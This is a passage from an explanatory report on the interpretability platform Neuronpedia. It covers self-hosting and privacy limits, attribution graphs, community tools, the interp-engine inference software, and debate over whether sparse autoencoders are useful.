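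In *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*, Lin (2025) gives an example of what researchers can do with an SAE once its data is online. SAEs often suffer from feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on words that have a more specific feature, so a feature for words beginning with "z" might miss "zebra". Lin's team found a feature for "z" words in one of Chanin's SAEs and used the hosted site's API to test it on 427 such words from an English Scrabble list. It activated on all of them. The team did not report testing words beginning with other letters, so the feature may also activate on some of those. Lin did not regard feature absorption as solved.

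### Whether the data can stay private

Lin promised in the announcement that people could host Neuronpedia with their own model and data, and "choose to make it public or private". A laboratory can run the webapp, database and inference server on its own machines and keep outsiders out. If it studies SAEs already in the public store, such as Bloom's, it can keep its findings private. However, the software sends every label search to OpenAI's embedding service.

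New data is harder to keep private. The documented way for a laboratory to load dashboards into its own database involves first uploading them to Neuronpedia's public storage. Neuronpedia's *Fall Update* (November 2025) confirms that exports of all the site's data are public. Dashboards include the activating texts, so a hospital using this route for an SAE trained on patient records would publish extracts from those records along with its results.

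The April 2026 README does not describe a way to load the converted files directly into a local database. This looks more like a gap in the tools and instructions than a limit of the design, because the laboratory already has the files on its own disk after the conversion and the database is ordinary Postgres. A developer could probably change the import code to read from a local folder or a private storage account, but they would have to work out how from the code and keep the change working as Neuronpedia released new versions.

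To test and steer the new features, the laboratory would also need its inference server to find the private SAE. The README explains how to make SAEDashboard use an edited copy of SAELens, but not how to make the inference server use one. In the README's example, Chanin submitted the new entry to the public SAELens list.

SAEDashboard offers a more limited private option. It can save feature dashboards as an HTML file that opens in any browser without Neuronpedia. The published example does this for 256 features of an SAE for GPT-2 Small. The file includes the activating texts and promoted words, but no database, label search or steering. SAEDashboard can also load cross-layer transcoders from local files, but not yet from Hugging Face. These are similar to SAEs but work across several layers.

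Downloading data from Neuronpedia is easier than adding it. According to Neuronpedia's *API and Exports*, anyone can browse the public store and download from it, and Neuronpedia can usually supply a missing full export of an SAE within 48 hours of an email.

### Lin's verdict on the set-up process

On 21 April 2025, three weeks after the release, Lin wrote that setup was "in a word, crap". A volunteer had recently helped the team investigate another user's problem. To reproduce it, the volunteer had to set up the inference server and send it the right requests, and it was "not obvious at all" how to do either. They eventually worked it out, but Lin did not expect to be so lucky every time.

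He said this was difficult because Neuronpedia is "many different things in one" and because the team could have done much more on documentation, examples, tests and abstractions (code that hides details a developer does not need). He chose to concentrate on the second problem, which the team could change, while still trying to add new functions. He also asked users to report any problems with the set-up. Anthony Duong, a graduate of the ARENA training programme in AI safety, was already fixing bugs, cleaning up the code and trying out the development process.

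The list of near-term goals that Lin published with the code already included some of the remedies, such as tutorials on loading one's own SAEs and dashboards, and automatic generation and upload of data that would retry after a failure. A year later, the README had step-by-step instructions for each service and a worked example for new dashboards. But simpler generation and upload was still a to-do item, Lin still had to arrange each upload by email, and an interrupted import had to restart from the beginning. SAEDashboard's page for version 0.7.3 describes its Neuronpedia integration as "currently only used internally", although the README includes instructions for outside researchers to use it.

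## Who used the code and how it changed, April 2025 to November 2026

Since the release, most recorded use of Neuronpedia has been through its public website and API. A few developers have built tools on its data and file formats, and a few others have improved the released code. No outside organisation appears to have publicly documented running its own copy.

### The hosted site and attribution graphs

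In May 2025, Anthropic released circuit-tracer, an open-source library for making attribution graphs. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it during their Anthropic fellowships, and Decode Research worked with them to make it available on Neuronpedia.

To make a graph, circuit-tracer runs a model on one prompt. It uses transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate what a model component computes, to express the work of each layer as a few active features. It then fixes two things at their values for that prompt: the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, and the factors by which the model rescales its activations. With these fixed, one feature's direct effect on a later one is a simple product:

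$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the strength of the earlier feature $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ is how much each unit of that strength adds to the input of the later feature $t$. The library calculates this for all pairs and removes the weakest features and links, because the full graph would be too large to read.

Neuronpedia's graph server does this on request, and the webapp shows each feature's label when the user hovers over it. The standard example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma 2 2B completes with "Austin". The graph suggests that the model goes from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. In August 2025 Neuronpedia began letting users test such interpretations by steering the features in the graph (Lin 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*). When Lin's team suppressed the "capital"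 features, the model answered "Texas". When they suppressed the "Texas" features, it answered "Albany", the capital of New York. Adding a California feature produced "Sacramento". Lin called such results strong evidence for the proposed steps, but not proof.

Lin (2025) reports in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that users had generated almost 5,000 graphs by 13 June 2025, and that the API had recently handled a record 100,000 calls in one day. The API figure is a poor measure of how many people were involved, because one script can make thousands of calls. The graph count is a better sign of interest, although users could also generate graphs with a single line of Python.

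Neuronpedia raised its API limits without charge for a few of the researchers who needed more than the normal limits allowed. In November 2025 it added Llama 3.3 70B, then its largest model, "by popular demand". Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* presents the addition as just in time for ICLR rebuttals, when authors at a major machine-learning conference answer their reviewers. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 140 GB, far more than most researchers' own machines can hold. The hosted API lets researchers work on a model this large without renting the several GPUs they would need to run the released code on it.

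### Tools built on Neuronpedia's data and formats

Neuronpedia published a schema for attribution graph files, adapted from Anthropic's format, and a validator that lists errors and missing fields. This let researchers upload graphs they made with their own software. In June 2025 the site could generate graphs only for Gemma 2 2B, but Goodfire, an interpretability company, had already uploaded one for GPT-2 Small, and EleutherAI had uploaded one for a small four-layer model.

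Giuseppe Birardi's Probe Prompting uses Neuronpedia to simplify these graphs. A graph can contain several features for the same concept, and users normally group them by hand into "supernodes". Birardi's tool automates the grouping by using additional prompts to test what the features respond to. On prompts about US state capitals, it produced groups easier to interpret than those from a method based on the features' geometry. Features in early layers tended to work across prompts, while later ones specialised in producing particular words.

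Birardi checked the simplified graphs with two of Neuronpedia's scores. The replacement score, about 0.54, estimates how much of the prompt's influence on the output passes through the chosen features, so nearly half passed through parts of the model that the simplified graph left unexplained. The completeness score, about 0.83, estimates how much of the input to those features and to the output the graph accounts for, giving more weight to the parts that most affect the output.

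Circuit-Motifs, by Michael J. Kenney, applies a method from systems biology to any graph in Neuronpedia's format. It looks for motifs, small patterns of connections that recur in a network. One well-known motif is the feed-forward loop, in which A affects B and both affect C. Kenney's background is in the physical sciences and machine learning. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) welcomed the tool in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* as an idea that automated research agents would be unlikely to try.

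Melissa Wessel's NP-Feature-Compare, a simpler tool, shows two Neuronpedia features side by side, for example one from the base version of Gemma 3 4B and one from the version trained to follow instructions.

All three tools depend on Neuronpedia's data, scores or file format, but none requires its developer to run a copy of the platform. They are evidence that the open data and formats are useful, but Neuronpedia could have offered both without publishing its code.

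### Forks, contributions and self-hosted copies

Public figures for the code repository are hard to interpret. On 14 April 2026, Ecosyste.ms recorded 794 stars, which are bookmarks by GitHub users, along with 98 forks and 72 open issues. An undated page on another index, SourcePulse's *neuronpedia*, shows 1,179 stars and no fork count. It gives the repository's age as three years, which suggests the page dates from around mid-2026 or later. The project may therefore have gained stars between the two counts, but SourcePulse also shows only one new star in the preceding 30 days.

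Forks are also weak evidence of use, because developers routinely fork a repository to propose a change to it, and many forks never diverge from the original. The owner of the GitHub fork *zazer0/neuronpedia* describes it as "my improvements", and at least one of those improvements went into the main code.

That improvement is the optional setting for reusing model files the user has already downloaded. Lin listed it in June 2025 with two other outside contributions. Anthony Duong added a request that splits text into tokens, set up a tool that measures how much of the code the tests cover, and tidied some of the Python. Shayan Sadeghieh, the volunteer who had struggled to set up the inference server in April, wrote the server's first integration tests, which check that its parts work together.

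These changes made the code easier to run and maintain, which was where Lin had most wanted help, but his small team had to review them. More of Sadeghieh's tests were still waiting for review in June, and Lin apologised for a backlog of proposed changes that had built up while the team worked on attribution graphs.

Larger contributions mostly came through separate projects. Anthropic's fellows wrote the technical part themselves, as Lin had hoped researchers would, but in their own library, circuit-tracer, which Neuronpedia's graph server then used. By July 2026, SAELens, which Neuronpedia also relies on, was receiving what Neuronpedia called a surge of outside contributions. Other people supplied trained components for the hosted site, which they could do without understanding Neuronpedia's code.

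There is still no well-documented example of an outside group running its own Neuronpedia from the released code. Groups may be doing so privately, as Lin intended the release to allow, and would have little reason to announce it. The number of such copies is unknown and can't be estimated from forks or from traffic to the hosted site.

### Labels for features that predict the next word

In June 2025 Lin's team also released a new auto-interp method, `np_max-act-logits`. The site's main method at the time, adapted from OpenAI's, focused on the tokens that activated a feature, so it worked badly for features that mainly predict what comes next.

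For example, the old method labelled one feature in a Gemma 2 2B transcoder "citation numbers", even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the labelling model. But in the feature's top texts, the token immediately after the strongest activation was always "8". The new method prompts the labelling model to find a pattern in a separate list of these following tokens, and it produced the label "say 8".

The method also shows the labelling model the output tokens that the feature promotes most. For another feature, the old label was a mixture of locations, political words and code. The promoted tokens were all cities, and the new label was "cities". This approach did not help with the "say 8" feature, because the tokens it promotes have nothing to do with the number. It might help with the cat feature described earlier, whose labels miss the word endings it promotes.

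Labels also became shorter. The instructions tell the model to avoid phrases such as "tokens related to", and one 23-word label became "sounds". Short labels are useful in an attribution graph, where dozens have to fit on the screen. Neuronpedia ran the method on the transcoders for layers 16 to 25 of Gemma 2 2B and made the results the default labels in graphs.

Lin acknowledged that the method might miss subtle patterns across longer passages because it often works from lists of tokens without their full context, though he had not found an example. He supported the method with individual features, not scores on a large sample, so it is unclear how often the new labels are more accurate rather than just shorter.

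Neuronpedia later added labelling methods for other kinds of model. In April 2026 it worked with OpenAI to display a model trained only on Python code. The existing methods gave almost everything in it labels like "snippets of code", so the team wrote a new method that produces labels such as "for loop and its iterable".

### From TransformerLens to interp-engine

The inference server in the 2025 release depended on TransformerLens. That library contains its own version of each model it supports, so researchers can read activations the same way from all of them. In *nnterp*, Dumas (2025) points out that someone has to adapt each new architecture by hand, and that the results can differ numerically from those of the original model. nnsight, from the research project NDIF, runs the original Hugging Face model instead. This preserves the model's exact behaviour, but the names of its internal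 parts vary between architectures. Dumas wrote nnterp to give those parts common names.

By January 2026 the hosted site had adopted nnsight for several newer models, including gpt-oss. Circuit-tracer added support for nnsight at about the same time. According to Chanin and colleagues, circuit-tracer could then make graphs for any model in Hugging Face's Transformers library once someone had written a short file matching up the names of the model's parts. Neuronpedia used this to add graphs for Gemma 3.

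On 31 August 2026 Neuronpedia released its own replacement, interp-engine, also as open source. It is built on vLLM, a program that many companies use to run language models quickly. Standard vLLM gives access only to the residual stream, according to Lin. With interp-engine, users can read or change activations at 34 standard points, called hook points, while the model is generating text.

A hook point is a named place in a model's computation, such as the residual stream after a layer or a point in the attention part of a layer. The names are the same for every architecture from GPT-2 to Gemma 4, so a researcher can run one script on several models and know that it reads the equivalent activations in each. This removes one cause of the mistake described earlier, feeding an SAE activations from the wrong side of a layer. The team compared the engine's outputs on more than 50 models with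 those of Transformers and other interpretability engines, and found errors in some of the other engines.

Lin gives two figures for speed, which measure different things:

- **Throughput:** For large models such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, interp-engine has over 40 times the throughput of Transformers. Throughput is the total amount of work a server completes in a given time, so this figure matters most to someone serving many users.
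- **Time for one task:** In a demonstration of the Jacobian lens on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, interp-engine finished about seven times faster than Transformers, with the same outputs. A job that took 70 seconds would take about ten.

Neither figure measures interp-engine against nnsight or TransformerLens, which the hosted site used before. The extra speed let Neuronpedia raise its rate limits, host larger models and allow longer texts.

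The hosted site now uses interp-engine for all its production work. It is unclear whether the engine has also replaced the inference server in the Neuronpedia repository. The engine has its own repository, and Lin did not mention the older server in the announcement. The April 2026 README, with its TransformerLens instructions, predates the engine by four months. Anyone who follows those instructions will run different, and probably slower, software than the hosted site does.

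### Whether the platform depends on sparse autoencoders

Neuronpedia was built around SAEs, so it is less useful if SAEs work badly. This objection became pressing in early 2025 with AxBench, the Stanford benchmark, whose title included the claim that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". In its tests, asking for a concept in the prompt worked better than steering with SAE features, and simple methods based on average activations detected concepts better than SAEs did.

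More recent work has strengthened the case against relying on SAEs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that ordinary neurons in open-weight models could steer behaviour about as well as trained methods. The neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons are already part of the model, so finding them doesn't require training an SAE.

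The best defense of Neuronpedia is that it has never been limited to SAEs. It began with neurons and added AxBench's own concepts. According to Neuronpedia, it returned to neurons in November 2026 on a much larger scale, with 8.6 million neurons and 1.3 million community explanations. Shone and Dunlap chose their neurons partly by using automated descriptions and the passages that activated the neurons most, which are the main contents of a Neuronpedia dashboard.

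Besides attribution graphs, the site has added other ways to study a model, including these two:

- **Natural language autoencoders** use one model to describe an activation in plain English and another to rebuild the activation from that description.
- **The Jacobian lens**, fitted separately to each model, lists concepts that are present in the model's activations at each token, even if they do not appear in its answer.

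In Neuronpedia's example of the lens, a Qwen model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answered correctly without writing out any reasoning, and the top entry in the lens was "spiders". By July 2026 the site offered ready-made lenses for 36 models.

Natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens do not need SAE features, so they answer the objection more fully than attribution graphs do. Attribution graphs use transcoders, which are also trained to find sparse features and can fail in similar ways. The graphs also omit part of the model's computation, because circuit-tracer fixes the attention patterns without explaining them. In April 2026 Neuronpedia added graphs from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University that include features for attention. These graphs help show why the model attended to one token rather than another, but they also depend on sparse features.

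The objection therefore applies more to the data released in 2025, which was mostly SAE features, than to the code. The webapp, database and label search can handle any unit with activating texts and a label. Laboratories also continue to publish SAEs, and the site now hosts sets for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. But all three ready-made configurations for a local inference server in the April 2026 README load SAEs, so a researcher who wants to study a model without them will gain more from the hosted site than from those instructions.
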